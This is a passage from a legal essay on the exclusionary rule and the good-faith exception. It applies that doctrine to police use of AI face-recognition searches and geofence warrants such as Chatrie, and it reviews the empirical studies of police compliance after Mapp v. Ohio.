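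Burger, who relied on Oaks, wrote that suppression "demonstrably" had not deterred deliberate violations. Oaks had been more careful, saying that his data gave little support to the claim of deterrence but did not disprove it.

Oaks and Burger both wanted victims to be able to recover damages whether or not anyone prosecuted them. Oaks would have made the officer or his employer pay, and Burger asked Congress to make the government pay through a special tribunal. Neither would give up exclusion until a substitute existed. Burger worried that police would take a sudden repeal to mean "open season" on criminals. Oaks suspected that relying on exclusion made officials less interested in building anything better, though he conceded that the states had failed to do so in the twelve years between *Wolf* and *Mapp*.

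Oaks wrote that any substitute for exclusion must attach a real consequence to violations and give courts regular occasions to interpret the law. A small penalty for every prohibited AI search would meet the first requirement more reliably than exclusion does, and it would protect people who are never charged. It would meet the second only if the agency, or someone it had searched for, could take a disputed penalty to a judge.

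## The case for excluding evidence only when officials are culpable

Oaks and Burger wanted to replace the exclusionary rule. The Supreme Court has kept it but increasingly reserves it for cases where officials were to blame for the breach. The argument is that exclusion is meant to deter, so it is worth losing a conviction only where there is misconduct to prevent. If an officer did what any careful officer would have done, excluding the evidence cannot make the next officer more careful. At most it will make her hesitate to do her job. On this view, a court should admit the evidence in such a case even though the search was unlawful.

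Despite its name, the good-faith exception requires more than an officer's sincerity. Courts ask whether a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the search was unlawful, so the exception does not cover an officer who honestly misunderstands a rule that every recruit learns.

### Whose mistake it was

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), an informant of unproven reliability told police in Burbank, California, that two people were selling drugs from their home. Officers watched the suspects, several prosecutors reviewed the application for a search warrant, and a state judge signed it. Federal courts later decided that the application had not shown probable cause. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the drugs could still be used as evidence. The officers had gone to a judge, as the Constitution generally requires, and the mistake was the judge's. The majority reasoned that judges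 have no stake in winning prosecutions, so the threat of losing evidence would not change how they read applications.

The majority left a defendant four ways to defeat the exception. He can show that the officer's sworn statement was knowingly or recklessly false, that it contained almost no facts, that the magistrate rubber-stamped it, or that the warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

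In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), a detective relied on an Illinois statute that let police inspect licensed car-parts dealers without a warrant, and found stolen cars at a Chicago wrecking yard. The next day, a federal court struck the statute down. The Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to admit the evidence, reasoning that officers should be able to rely on a law until a court strikes it down. Justice O'Connor, who had joined the majority in *Leon*, dissented. She thought that legislators, unlike judges, feel pressure to help the police, and that a single bad statute authorises thousands of searches. She worried that legislatures would gain a grace period during which police could use an unconstitutional law to win convictions.

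*Arizona v. Evans* (1995) involved a clerical mistake. Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street, and the computer in the patrol car showed a warrant for his arrest. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but apparently no clerk had told the sheriff's office. Officers arrested Evans and found marijuana. The Supreme Court allowed the marijuana as evidence by 7 to 2, again because court clerks are not part of the police and gain nothing from convictions.

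The judge, the legislature and the clerk were all outside the police. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Court allowed evidence despite a mistake by the police themselves. A police employee had failed to update a database, which still listed a warrant that was no longer valid. The majority, by 5 to 4, asked how serious the fault was. Under *Herring*, courts exclude evidence to deter deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances "recurring or systemic negligence". Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, and gross negligence means falling far below ordinary care. The fault must also be serious enough to justify the harm that excluding evidence does to the justice system. One forgotten update did not meet this standard, and the county's staff remembered no similar error.

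*Davis v. United States* (2011) applied the same reasoning to police who relied on court precedent. Officers arrested Willie Davis, a passenger in a stopped car, and found a revolver in the jacket he had left on the seat. The federal appeals court for the region had long allowed such searches, but while Davis was appealing, the Supreme Court ruled them unlawful in another case. The Court still allowed the gun as evidence, by 7 to 2, because the officers had followed binding precedent at the time. *Davis* also restated the culpability test in general terms. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), the Court used similar reasoning under another doctrine, admitting drugs found after an unlawful stop partly because the officer had been at most negligent.

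Lower courts have not always followed this language. Many still suppress evidence when an officer misjudges whether a street search is lawful, without asking how culpable the mistake was. If they applied *Herring* literally, they would no longer suppress evidence because of an officer's ordinary carelessness.

### Carelessness can still respond to incentives

The argument is strongest for the officers in *Krull* and *Davis*, who could not have avoided the mistake by taking more care. It is weaker for record-keeping errors that more care would have prevented.

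Suppose a sheriff's list contains some cancelled warrants, and checking it against court files would take 40 hours a year. The stale entries cause six wrongful arrests a year, and in one of them officers find drugs. If courts excluded the drugs and the sheriff valued a conviction at 20 hours of work, he still would not check the list. Now suppose he connects the list to plate readers that scan every passing car, and the stale entries cause 60 wrongful arrests and ten drug cases a year. Exclusion would then lose him the equivalent of 200 hours of work, so the check would be worthwhile. Under *Herring*, courts would admit the drugs in both situations until a defendant proved that the errors were systemic.

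The majority may have been right that excluding evidence for one clerk's lapse would achieve little in a rural Alabama county in 2004. But automation multiplies the arrests that follow from each uncorrected record, while correcting the record takes about as much work as before. The exception therefore makes less sense for a camera network than for a clerk who looked up names by telephone.

In her *Herring* dissent, Justice Ginsburg also asked how a defendant without money could prove that a police database was recklessly kept. He would need access to the agency's records and perhaps an audit of the whole system, which courts seldom order for one drug case. A legislature could solve this problem at fairly low cost by requiring agencies to publish error counts for their lists and face search systems, which would give defendants a starting point.

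### Trusting the software

Officers increasingly rely on private companies' products, but none of these five cases involved one. The reasoning in *Evans* may not protect these officers, because the court clerk in that case had no interest in convictions, whereas a vendor sells to police departments and profits if its matches seem useful. A court could therefore reasonably treat a vendor's carelessness like a police employee's. Even then, *Herring* would excuse an isolated lapse.

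Culpability matters only after a court has found a breach. With face searches, the breach would usually be an arrest or a home search without probable cause, because the Supreme Court has not held that running the software is itself a search. For example, a detective might receive a match with a score of 98%, arrest the man and find a stolen phone in his pocket. The score measures how similar the software finds the two faces, not the probability that they belong to the same person.

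Even when facial recognition software rarely errs on any one comparison, most of the matches from a large database can be wrong. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of different faces in a million and searches nine million photographs. Each search would produce about nine wrong matches. Even if the software also found the culprit, only about one match in ten would be correct. A detective would have good reason to investigate all ten people, but not to arrest any of them on the match alone.

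Police are not reckless merely because they rely on a tool with a known error rate. They also rely on eyewitnesses and drug-sniffing dogs, which make mistakes too. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's certification or training can be reason enough to trust its signal, though the defendant may argue that the tests were too lax. If an independent laboratory has tested a face search product on photographs like those the police use, and a detective treats the result as the laboratory advises, she has acted reasonably even if the match is wrong. A vendor's own accuracy claim is weaker support, especially if the vendor measured accuracy on passport photographs and the detective has a blurred frame from a shop camera.

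A detective's culpability depends on whether she used the match for something its error rate could not support. A written warning makes that easier to prove. In 2019 the Michigan State Police sent Detroit detectives a face search result for a man who had stolen watches from a shop. The sheet warned that the result was not a positive identification and did not give them probable cause to arrest anyone. A detective who reads that and arrests someone on the match alone ignores a risk she was told about, and a court should have little trouble calling the arrest reckless.

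The Detroit detectives did not rely on the match alone. They showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on video, and she picked the man the software had suggested. A magistrate then approved a warrant, and police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent. Because the software chooses people who look like the thief, a witness is likely to pick the same face, and her choice is much weaker evidence than it seems. But if police had found evidence against Williams, the warrant would have given prosecutors a strong argument that the police acted in good faith. A warning not to rely on a match alone therefore does little to make detectives culpable, since they can satisfy it with one weak extra step.

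A warrant protects officers less if they hid the software's role. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant if the officer lied in the application or was reckless about the truth, and lower courts apply the same test to omitted facts. The judge adds the missing facts and asks whether there would still have been probable cause. An application that says "investigators identified" the suspect, without mentioning the match or its warning, is open to that challenge, and *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio murder case, involves a dispute of this kind. Under *Leon*, courts must consider whether the officers who supplied the information acted reasonably, as well as those who carried out the search, so an analyst who deletes the warning before forwarding the match should not be able to rely on the detective's innocence.

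In 2009 a San Francisco police plate reader misread one digit of Denise Green's licence plate and reported her car as stolen. The photograph was too blurred to read, and the stolen plate belonged to a grey truck, not a burgundy Lexus like Green's. Officers stopped her anyway and held her at gunpoint in handcuffs. She sued for damages, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable because nobody had checked the plate. The department had taught officers to check each alert, which made the failure harder to excuse.

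An officer's good excuse for following department policy does not excuse the department. If a police chief writes a policy that lets analysts run searches that a statute forbids, the analysts may have done nothing worse than obey orders, while the chief broke the law on purpose or without reading it. Courts that look only at the analyst will find nobody culpable. Under *Herring*, courts can also consider the department's fault, because a policy that has every analyst break the law is a systemic failure. Otherwise a department could keep all its evidence by making sure its analysts never learn the law.

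The test also rewards agencies for not knowing how often their software is wrong. An agency that never tests its system can call each mistake isolated, but a test showing that a third of its alerts are wrong would give defendants strong evidence against it. Justice O'Connor saw this problem in *Evans*. She agreed that the marijuana Phoenix police had found could be used as evidence, but warned that although police are entitled to the advantages of new computer technology, they may not "rely on it blindly." She did not think police could reasonably trust records that nobody checked for accuracy and that routinely led to false arrests. Applied to AI, her view would make an agency culpable for using a system it had never tested, so agencies would no longer benefit from avoiding tests. Few defendants have won with that argument.

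### Chatrie's seven years

The geofence case, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), began with a robbery at about 4.50 pm on 20 May 2019. According to the Supreme Court, a man drew a gun at a credit union in Midlothian and left on foot with $195,000. Video and witnesses showed that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone. The police learned nothing else, and on 14 June they asked a Virginia magistrate for a warrant addressed to Google.

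The warrant had three steps, following a procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

1. Google would give police the locations, without names, of every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. The officers would try to narrow the list, and Google would show them where the remaining phones had gone over two hours, inside or outside the circle.
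3. The officers would try to narrow it again, and Google would name the owners of the phones that were left.

Google first produced data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, then the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area right after it.

The warrant said almost nothing about how the officers should narrow the list. Justice Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that they first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. Even the data on the remaining nine showed some people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

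In 2022 the trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but let the prosecution use the evidence. The detective had obtained geofence warrants before and had consulted prosecutors, and no court had told him that such warrants were unlawful, so the judge found that he had reasonably relied on this one. Chatrie pleaded guilty on condition that he could appeal, and received a sentence of nearly twelve years.

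A three-judge appeal panel upheld the ruling in 2024 for a different reason, deciding two to one that the police had not searched anything because Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. The full Fourth Circuit then reheard the case. In *United States v. Chatrie* (2025), it upheld the conviction in a single sentence and split seven to seven on whether the police had carried out a search. According to Berman's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered*, fourteen judges joined the result, eight wrote or led concurring opinions and one dissented. Chief Judge Diaz relied on good faith alone and expected critics to accuse him of putting off the question of whether there was a search.

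The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the police had searched Chatrie's location data. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six justices on the winning side, said people reasonably expect their phone's location records to stay private, even when police ask for only two hours of them. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the records as Chatrie's property. The Court had refused from the start to consider good faith, and it left the Fourth Circuit to reconsider that question along with the validity of the warrant.

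Justice Alito, dissenting, called Chatrie's chances of suppression "virtually zero". He thought the majority's opinion affected none of the four exceptions to *Leon*. The Court had never explained how to write a warrant for location data held by a company, so he thought it nearly impossible to show that any officer who used this kind of warrant had acted in bad faith. He concluded that the majority had given advice without deciding anything that mattered to Chatrie. The majority replied that the Fourth Circuit could still grant Chatrie relief, and quoted *Leon*, under which courts may settle the constitutional question first "to guide future action by law enforcement officers and magistrates."

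The Fourth Circuit has not yet ruled. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the warrant too broad, and Mealey's' *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the court set the case for argument. The trial judge already found the warrant too broad in 2022, so the same finding would not free Chatrie. He needs the court to say that reasonable officers would have seen the defect. His best fact is probably the request for all 19 users, since officers who had read their warrant should have known to narrow the list. The detective's earlier warrants and the prosecutors' advice weigh against him, and Alito's prediction looks likely to come true.

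### The first case every time

Critics think the *Chatrie* pattern will repeat with each new technology. When police start using a tool, no court has ruled on it, so officers can reasonably believe it is lawful. By the time a court rules, police may have moved on to another tool, for which they have the same excuse. Techdirt's *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) objects that the defendant who wins the precedent gets nothing from it, while the police are excused.

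The dates support the critics. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location records onto users' own phones, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. The ruling came eleven months later. If Alito is right about good faith, exclusion will have done almost nothing to control geofence warrants while Google could still answer them.

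Courts have also admitted evidence against other defendants after finding that the police needed a valid warrant and didn't have one. In 2018, Timothy Carpenter won a ruling that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a person's location records from a phone company. The following year, an appeals court still upheld his conviction because investigators, like the officer in *Krull*, had relied on a statute, in this case a federal one that let them get the records without a warrant. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), another appeals court held that the Constitution forbids geofence warrants altogether but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, according to *Beyond Geofence Warrants* in Criminal Legal News.

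Kerr, who argued Davis's side before the Supreme Court, wants defendants to have a reason to bring unclear rules before judges. *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions* (Kerr, 2026), a comment on *Chatrie*, raises the same concern. In *Trawling for Herring* (2011), Jennifer Laurin, a law professor at the University of Texas, traced *Herring*'s emphasis on culpability to the immunity rules in damages suits. As a result of this borrowing, unsettled law can now protect officials from both exclusion and damages.

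In their *Reply Brief* (2025), Chatrie's lawyers also objected that the government treated a magistrate's signature as enough to establish good faith. Every geofence warrant has one. On that theory, they argued, each conviction could stand on good faith alone, and the Supreme Court would never review the technique.

### Why the law still moves

The Supreme Court was still able to review *Chatrie* because courts may decide the constitutional question before turning to good faith. When they do, police and magistrates learn the rule even if the defendant goes to prison. The day after *Chatrie*, the Court vacated two other geofence rulings, one from Texas's highest criminal court and one from a federal appeals court, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). The digital rights group EFF plans to cite *Chatrie* against other kinds of data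 searches, whatever the Fourth Circuit decides. Since the majority's reasoning covers ordinary use of phone apps, officers who buy or demand similar records from another company will find it harder to say that they had no warning.

Courts may also skip the constitutional question, as Chief Judge Diaz did, which weakens this reply. Supreme Court justices can choose cases in order to settle the law, but a busy trial judge who is certain to admit the evidence has good reason to rule only on good faith. Appeals courts could remove much of the delay by requiring judges to decide first whether the search was lawful, though this would create some extra work.

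Defendants may have reason to challenge a search even when their odds are poor, as Chatrie did for seven years. Those facing long sentences will often pursue a small chance of success when others do the work, and their lawyers may care about the precedent as much as about the client. Eight federal public defender offices supported Chatrie before the Fourth Circuit, along with the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF. The *Davis* majority similarly noted that defendants in places where no binding precedent protects the police would still challenge the same kind of search. This argument is more convincing for a bank robbery than for a shoplifting case that began with a face search, where the defendant faces a fine and has no support from civil liberties groups.

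The strongest answer to the first-case problem applies to statutes. Nobody knows exactly how the Constitution's ban on "unreasonable" searches applies to a new tool until judges decide, but from the day it takes effect, a statute can clearly bar police from running face searches without a warrant. An analyst who runs one anyway cannot claim that the law was unsettled, and if the software required a warrant number, her false entry shows that she acted deliberately. The culpability test works well here, provided that the statute is clear and the agency has told its staff about it. A statute that allows face searches "where reasonably necessary" would bring back the first-case problem, because its meaning would be unsettled until judges interpreted it. Whether a good-faith exception should apply to a breach of statute depends mostly on what the legislature writes.

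The *Davis* majority said that, if constitutional law did stop developing, the Supreme Court could make an exception for a defendant who persuades it to overrule one of its own precedents. Extending that exception to anyone who wins a ruling on a new technology would preserve defendants' incentive to bring challenges, while losing roughly one conviction for each question that courts settle. For geofence warrants, prosecutors would have lost the location evidence against one bank robber, and courts would have set a rule for a technique that police had used many thousands of times.

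The objection is that this would be unfair to another defendant whom police found with an identical warrant, who would stay in prison because his lawyer filed later. In *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987), the Supreme Court rejected such unequal treatment and held that a new constitutional rule must apply to every case still on appeal. But under *Davis* the new rule applies to all those defendants without the remedy, so at present they are equal only in that none of them gets the evidence excluded.

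## Whether police changed after Mapp v. Ohio

Defenders and critics of exclusion disagree partly about what police do differently once courts start refusing their evidence. The best chance to find out came in June 1961, when *Mapp* required about half the states to adopt the exclusionary rule at once. Oaks lists 24 states that had no such rule a year earlier, including New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, and four more that excluded only some unlawful evidence.

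Economists call an event like this a natural experiment, because an outside decision sorts places into groups much as a researcher would. The 24 states did not choose the date, so the change probably did not result from local reforms already under way in policing. The other states carried on as before, so they give an idea of what would have happened without the ruling. The Fourth Amendment had bound state officers since 1949, so the 1961 ruling mainly changed the penalty for violating it. Researchers cannot repeat the comparison within the United States, because every state has had to exclude illegally seized evidence since then.

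Nobody had counted unlawful searches. Police seldom record a search they know to be illegal, especially when they find nothing. Researchers had to use the records police and courts kept, such as arrests, confiscated property, search warrants and rulings on motions to suppress. Oaks warned that exclusion can change these records without changing the searches. For example, an officer might keep taking dice from gamblers but throw them away instead of logging them.

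The change was also less abrupt than it looks. As the political scientist Canon (1974) pointed out in *Is the Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?*, *Mapp* did not define an unlawful search. The Supreme Court filled in the definition case by case over the next decade. Until it did, some states used loose definitions that left many old practices lawful.

### Training and opinion

Training is the easiest change to document. New York's police commissioner ordered officers retrained after *Mapp*, and Bandes, following Kamisar, sees reason to think they had received no training in search law before then. *Exclusionary Rule* describes similar new training programmes in other states that *Mapp* forced to change.

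Justice Frank Murphy tried to measure the effect of excluding evidence on police training in 1949, for his dissent in *Wolf*. He wrote to 38 large cities, received 26 replies and described 11 of them, which suggested that police trained more where courts excluded evidence. Oaks objected that Murphy had not disclosed the other replies, and that training is only a first step, because researchers still have to find out whether trained officers act differently.

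In 1963, Stuart Nagel sent questionnaires to a police chief, a prosecutor, a judge, a defence lawyer and an official of the American Civil Liberties Union in each state, and got 113 answers. In the states that *Mapp* had forced to start excluding illegally obtained evidence, 75% of respondents said that police obeyed search law more than they had in 1960. But 57% said the same in states that already excluded such evidence, so most of the reported improvement probably had some other cause or wasn't real. The gap between the two groups of states was smaller for police training, at 87% against 77%.

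The two groups differed most on whether police searches had become less effective. In the newly bound states, 43% thought they had, compared with 9% elsewhere. Some respondents may only have been repeating complaints they had heard from police. But if officers had been ignoring the ruling, respondents would have had little reason to think searches had become less effective.

### Cincinnati and Toronto

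Oaks chose Cincinnati because its police kept unusually thorough records and because *Mapp*, an Ohio case, must have been well known there. He collected twelve years of figures on weapons, narcotics and gambling, the crimes in which police depend most on searches. He found no change in weapons and narcotics arrests or convictions that he could connect with the ruling. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year before the ruling to 308 a year after. However, the vice squad had started to cut back its gambling raids in 1959, two years before *Mapp*, so the ruling could not have prompted the cutback.

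The department also kept a property book, which listed things officers seized as evidence separately from things they confiscated without meaning to use them in court. Oaks compared the 18 months before *Mapp* with the 18 months after. Seizures of guns, knives and drugs stayed about the same. Police seized 41% fewer sets of cards and dice as evidence, roughly in line with a 36% fall in raids. The number of sets they only confiscated fell by 82%, from an average of 127 every six months to 23.

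Oaks thought *Mapp* might explain part of the 82% decline, although that decline also seems to have begun before the ruling. If he was right, the threat of losing evidence cannot have been the direct reason, because nobody had planned to offer these cards and dice as evidence. Officers would have had to take the ruling as a sign that search law now mattered generally. That is possible, and Oaks thought this educational influence was probably the most important of the rule's indirect effects, but it is not the mechanism the Supreme Court usually describes.

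Police in several cities told Oaks that they often had to break search rules to recover stolen goods, so a force that began to obey the rules should recover less. To look for such a drop, he compared Cincinnati with Toronto, because Canada had no exclusionary rule. From 1962 to 1967, each city recovered a larger share of stolen property than the other in three of the six years, which suggests no effect. But Cincinnati's share fell every year from 1963 while Toronto's rose. Oaks read this as a possible slow response to *Mapp*, though he admitted that it was inconclusive.

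Oaks also reported that police officials, prosecutors and a judge in Toronto all insisted that officers cared about obeying the rules. He suggested that internal discipline, criticism from prosecutors and the real prospect of damages suits might explain this. If so, a police force can respect search law without an exclusionary rule. But his evidence was a handful of conversations with people who had reason to be proud of their police. When Canon interviewed police and defence lawyers in Vancouver in 1973, they agreed that officers sometimes violated people's privacy, and none could remember a successful damages suit in recent years.

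### Drugs that suspects dropped

In 1968 law students at Columbia University published what Oaks considered the most significant study since *Mapp*. They examined misdemeanour narcotics arrests in New York City during the September-to-March periods immediately before and after the ruling. Each file contained the arresting officer's account of how he had found the drugs.

Before *Mapp*, an officer could testify that he had searched a man's pockets without grounds and still win the case, but afterwards the same testimony would lose it. If the man had thrown drugs on the ground, however, the officer had not searched him and could lawfully pick them up. The table uses Oaks's summary of the results. The last two columns apply his percentages to the number of arrests, so they are approximate.

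| Officers | All arrests, before and after | Drugs hidden on the person | Drugs dropped or thrown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics Bureau | 1,468 → 726 | 514 → 22 | 250 → 312 |
| Uniformed | 316 → 330 | 98 → 30 | 44 → 69 |
| Plainclothes | 507 → 625 | 122 → 25 | 56 → 106 |

The students concluded that uniformed officers were getting around *Mapp* by falsely claiming that suspects had dropped drugs. These officers made about as many arrests as before, but they reported 68 fewer arrests for hidden drugs and about 44 more in which the suspect had dropped the drugs or was visibly holding them. One would expect this pattern if many officers kept searching people and changed only their accounts of how they found the drugs. Two judges and two prosecutors whom the students interviewed agreed, and New York lawyers came to call these "dropsy" cases.

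Police and prosecutors gave Oaks a more innocent explanation. They said an officer without a warrant might rush at a suspect, hoping to make him panic and throw the drugs away in plain sight. If so, exclusion had changed what officers did on the street, but not in the way the Supreme Court intended.

Neither explanation works for the Narcotics Bureau. It made 492 fewer arrests for hidden drugs and only about 62 more for dropped ones, so false stories about dropped drugs can account for at most about an eighth of the decline. The bureau halved its arrests overall. The students thought it had responded so strongly because it was small and close-knit, which let commanders retrain it quickly. The bureau's response is some of the best evidence for systemic deterrence, and it suggests that a central unit running face searches might respond faster than a whole police force.

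Sarah Barlow, who had helped gather the data, also found that officers reported fewer drugs in plain view inside homes, and she inferred that they were searching fewer homes. Canon explains that lying about an indoor search is harder because the officer also has to explain how he got in.

The study covers one city and two six-month periods, and relies on reports by the officers whose honesty was in question. According to Oaks, samples of 100 cases from 1964 and 1966 confirmed the trends. Canon thought these samples were too small, and the law and the duties of police divisions had changed by then. The students wrote that police practices had not changed substantially, but that the situation was better than before. An officer today could conceal an unlawful face search in much the same way, by attributing the match to an anonymous tip.

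### Counting suppression motions

Several researchers looked at how often judges suppressed evidence, reasoning that if the rule deterred illegal searches, judges would have little to suppress. Oaks sampled 12 court days in Chicago in 1969 and found that judges dismissed 45% of gambling defendants after granting a motion to suppress, down from 76% in 1950. The 1969 figures were 33% for narcotics defendants and 24% for those charged with carrying a concealed weapon. He argued that a police force that took search law seriously would lose only a small fraction of its cases this way.

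In Washington, by contrast, judges granted motions to suppress for only 4% of narcotics charges and 1% of weapons charges in felony cases in 1965. Oaks warned against concluding that Washington's police were better. Washington prosecutors reviewed each case before it went to court and dropped those in which they expected to lose the evidence, while in Chicago the police filed charges with almost no review. If officers in both cities searched unlawfully in 30 of every 100 cases, and Washington's prosecutors dropped 27 of those 30 before anyone filed a motion, judges would see only three unlawful searches in the remaining 73 cases, or about 4%.

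Spiotto's *Search and Seizure* (1973) extended the Chicago figures, using some of the same data as Oaks, with whom he had worked as a law student. According to Canon, judges granted 87% of the motions in 1969 and 77% in 1971, and these motions freed about 35% and then 30% of the defendants charged with the three kinds of crime. Spiotto also found that defendants were filing many more motions in narcotics and weapons cases than earlier in the 1960s. He argued that the number should have fallen if the rule deterred unlawful searches.

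This doesn't follow, because the number of motions also depends on how many people police arrest and how good the defendants' lawyers are. The Chicago court that Oaks studied had 288 narcotics defendants in all of 1950, and 457 on just the 12 days he sampled in 1969. Defence lawyers also became more willing to file motions. Many of the prosecutors and public defenders whom Canon interviewed said that lawyers now moved to suppress evidence almost automatically, whatever the merits.

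Chicago's figures also cannot show the effect of *Mapp*, because Illinois had a rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence since the 1920s. They do establish that Chicago police still often searched unlawfully after more than forty years under that rule, at least for crimes in which they cared little about convictions. Nobody knows how many more such searches they would have made without the rule.

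Canon asked prosecutors and public defenders in other cities how often judges granted motions to exclude evidence. In 39 of 65 cities the answer was 10% of the time or less, and in only one was it more than half. These estimates were rough, and some judges may have denied motions because they disliked the rule. Of 24 public defenders who described their local judges, ten said the judges would deny a motion unless the defence had an overwhelming case. The rate is therefore an unreliable measure of whether police obeyed the law, since hostile judges can lower it and careless prosecutors can raise it.

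### Arrests and warrants in other cities

Canon thought Oaks had put too much weight on Cincinnati. He collected arrest figures for 14 cities in states that he classed as having no exclusionary rule before *Mapp*, and added arrests for handling stolen property to the three crimes Oaks had used. Five cities, including Cincinnati, Boston and New York, showed little response to *Mapp*. Baltimore, Buffalo, Philadelphia and perhaps Akron showed a significant response, and results in the other five were mixed.

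Canon's most striking example was Baltimore, where combined arrests for weapons, narcotics and stolen property fell by 38% between 1960 and 1962. In Cincinnati, arrests in the same three categories rose by 6%. Canon wrote that it would be hard to attribute most of Baltimore's fall to anything except the exclusionary rule.

His own figures give reason to doubt that. Baltimore police made 502 narcotics arrests in 1960 but only 221 in 1961. If they had kept up the 1960 pace until the Court ruled on 19 June, they would have made about 234 arrests by then, more than in all of 1961, so the decline must have begun before *Mapp*. The 1960 figure was also abnormal, since the department had made only 239 narcotics arrests the year before. And Oaks lists Maryland among the four states that already had a partial exclusionary rule, so the ruling changed less in Baltimore than in most of the other cities.

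Search warrants are better evidence. An officer who expects a court to admit whatever he finds has little reason to ask a magistrate for permission, and before 1961 police in states without exclusion rarely did. Minneapolis police obtained no search warrants for several years in the 1950s, and Denver police obtained fewer than 25 a year. Michael Ban, another political scientist, went through the records in Cincinnati and Boston and counted them. Canon reprints his figures:

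| Period | Cincinnati | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 3 | 176 |
| 1959 | 0 | 186 |
| 1960 | 7 | 267 |
| January–May 1961 | 3 | 150 |
| June–December 1961 | 25 | 538 |
| 1962 | 38 | 834 |
| 1963 | 100 | 940 |
| 1964 | 113 | 574 |
| 1965 | 89 | 560 |

Exclusion, or at least the Supreme Court's decision to impose it, changed what police did. In Boston the average number of search warrants per month jumped from 30 to 77 in the middle of 1961, when the Court decided Mapp. It is hard to think of another cause for so sudden a change in that month, and Cincinnati's figures shifted at the same time. New York police had rarely used search warrants before the ruling but obtained almost 18,000 in the next five years.

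It is harder to say how much the rule reduced unlawful searches. A hundred warrants a year is very few for a city the size of Cincinnati, where police made about 1,100 arrests in 1963 for the four crimes Canon studied. Many of those arrests would not have required a search warrant, but some surely followed searches that did. Canon concluded that a larger share of searches had become lawful, but conceded that police might not have made fewer unlawful ones. Ban was more pessimistic and judged that the rule had a spotty effect in Boston and almost none in Cincinnati, where a political machine linked police, prosecutors and judges, and nobody had much reason to enforce an unpopular ruling.

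Canon also asked whether the effect grew with time. In the early 1970s he sent questionnaires to police, prosecutors and public defenders in cities of more than 100,000 people. In the 80 cities that gave figures, police used an average of 440 search warrants a year, or about 1.1 for every 1,000 residents. Cities in states that *Mapp* had forced to exclude illegally obtained evidence used about as many warrants as the rest. Nearly four-fifths of the cities that could make the comparison reported an increase of at least 50% since 1967 or 1968. Detroit went from 45 warrants in 1968 to 1,657 in 1972.

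Narcotics cases were rising in those years, and respondents on average attributed 55% of the increase in search warrants to them and 24% to court rulings. Canon replied that more drug crime explains why police searched more, but not why they sought warrants first.

He had better evidence from *Chimel v. California* (1969), where the Supreme Court held that officers who arrest someone at home may search only the area within that person's reach. Before then, some departments had timed arrests so that they could search a whole house without a warrant. The share of departments whose policy limited officers to the narrower area rose from 28% in 1967–68 to 85% by the time of the survey. Many cited *Chimel* or other court rulings as the reason, and none gave a different reason. Departments had reason to make their policies look lawful when answering the survey, so the true change was probably smaller.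 Even so, most police departments seem to have rewritten their rules within four years of a ruling that could make them lose evidence if they violated it.

### What such data can show

Oaks thought his evidence gave little reason to believe that exclusion makes police search unlawfully less often, but he added that it "falls short of establishing that it does not." A study can fail to find an effect because there was none or because the measure was too crude to detect it.

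Cincinnati's weapons arrests show how crudely arrest counts measure police compliance with *Mapp*. If 40% of those arrests had depended on unlawful searches, and *Mapp* had stopped a quarter of those searches, arrests would have fallen by 10%. But they had already fallen by 36% between 1958 and 1959 for reasons unrelated to any ruling. Nobody could detect a 10% effect in figures that vary so much, even though it would mean that police had given up a quarter of their unlawful searches for weapons.

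Canon argued that researchers had also expected too much too soon. A visitor to the American South in 1956 would have called the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools a failure, but few people would now abandon the ruling on that evidence. This is a fair reason for patience, but it makes the claim of deterrence difficult to test, because a small effect in 1962 might only mean that change takes time, and a large one in 1973 might be due to narcotics.

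Canon and Schlesinger (1984) disagreed about what the research showed. Canon maintained that it was imperfect and supported neither side. His two methods, drawing inferences from records and asking officials, had produced the same results. Steven Schlesinger, a critic of the exclusionary rule, suspected that some officials had lied on the questionnaires. He objected that Canon's sample was neither random nor representative, and said that all but one of the seven studies they discussed had found that the rule does not generally deter.

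The complaint about the sample is justified. Canon's 14 cities were those for which a Wisconsin library happened to have complete enough police reports, and fewer than half of the police departments and prosecutors answered his questionnaire. Departments that obeyed the law may well have been more willing to reply. Schlesinger's tally is less persuasive because several of the studies that critics rely on each cover only one city, and Spiotto and Oaks used data from the same city.

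The main dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. Schlesinger said that the rule's defenders do, because the Supreme Court justifies the rule as a deterrent and because it has known drawbacks. Canon thought that judges should not abandon a constitutional policy on weak evidence. If the data are as inconclusive as Canon said, the burden of proof decides the argument. Kamisar had written in 1959 that the lack of proof that exclusion worked mattered less than the ample proof that every alternative had failed. Oaks replied that the failure of the alternatives did not make exclusion effective.

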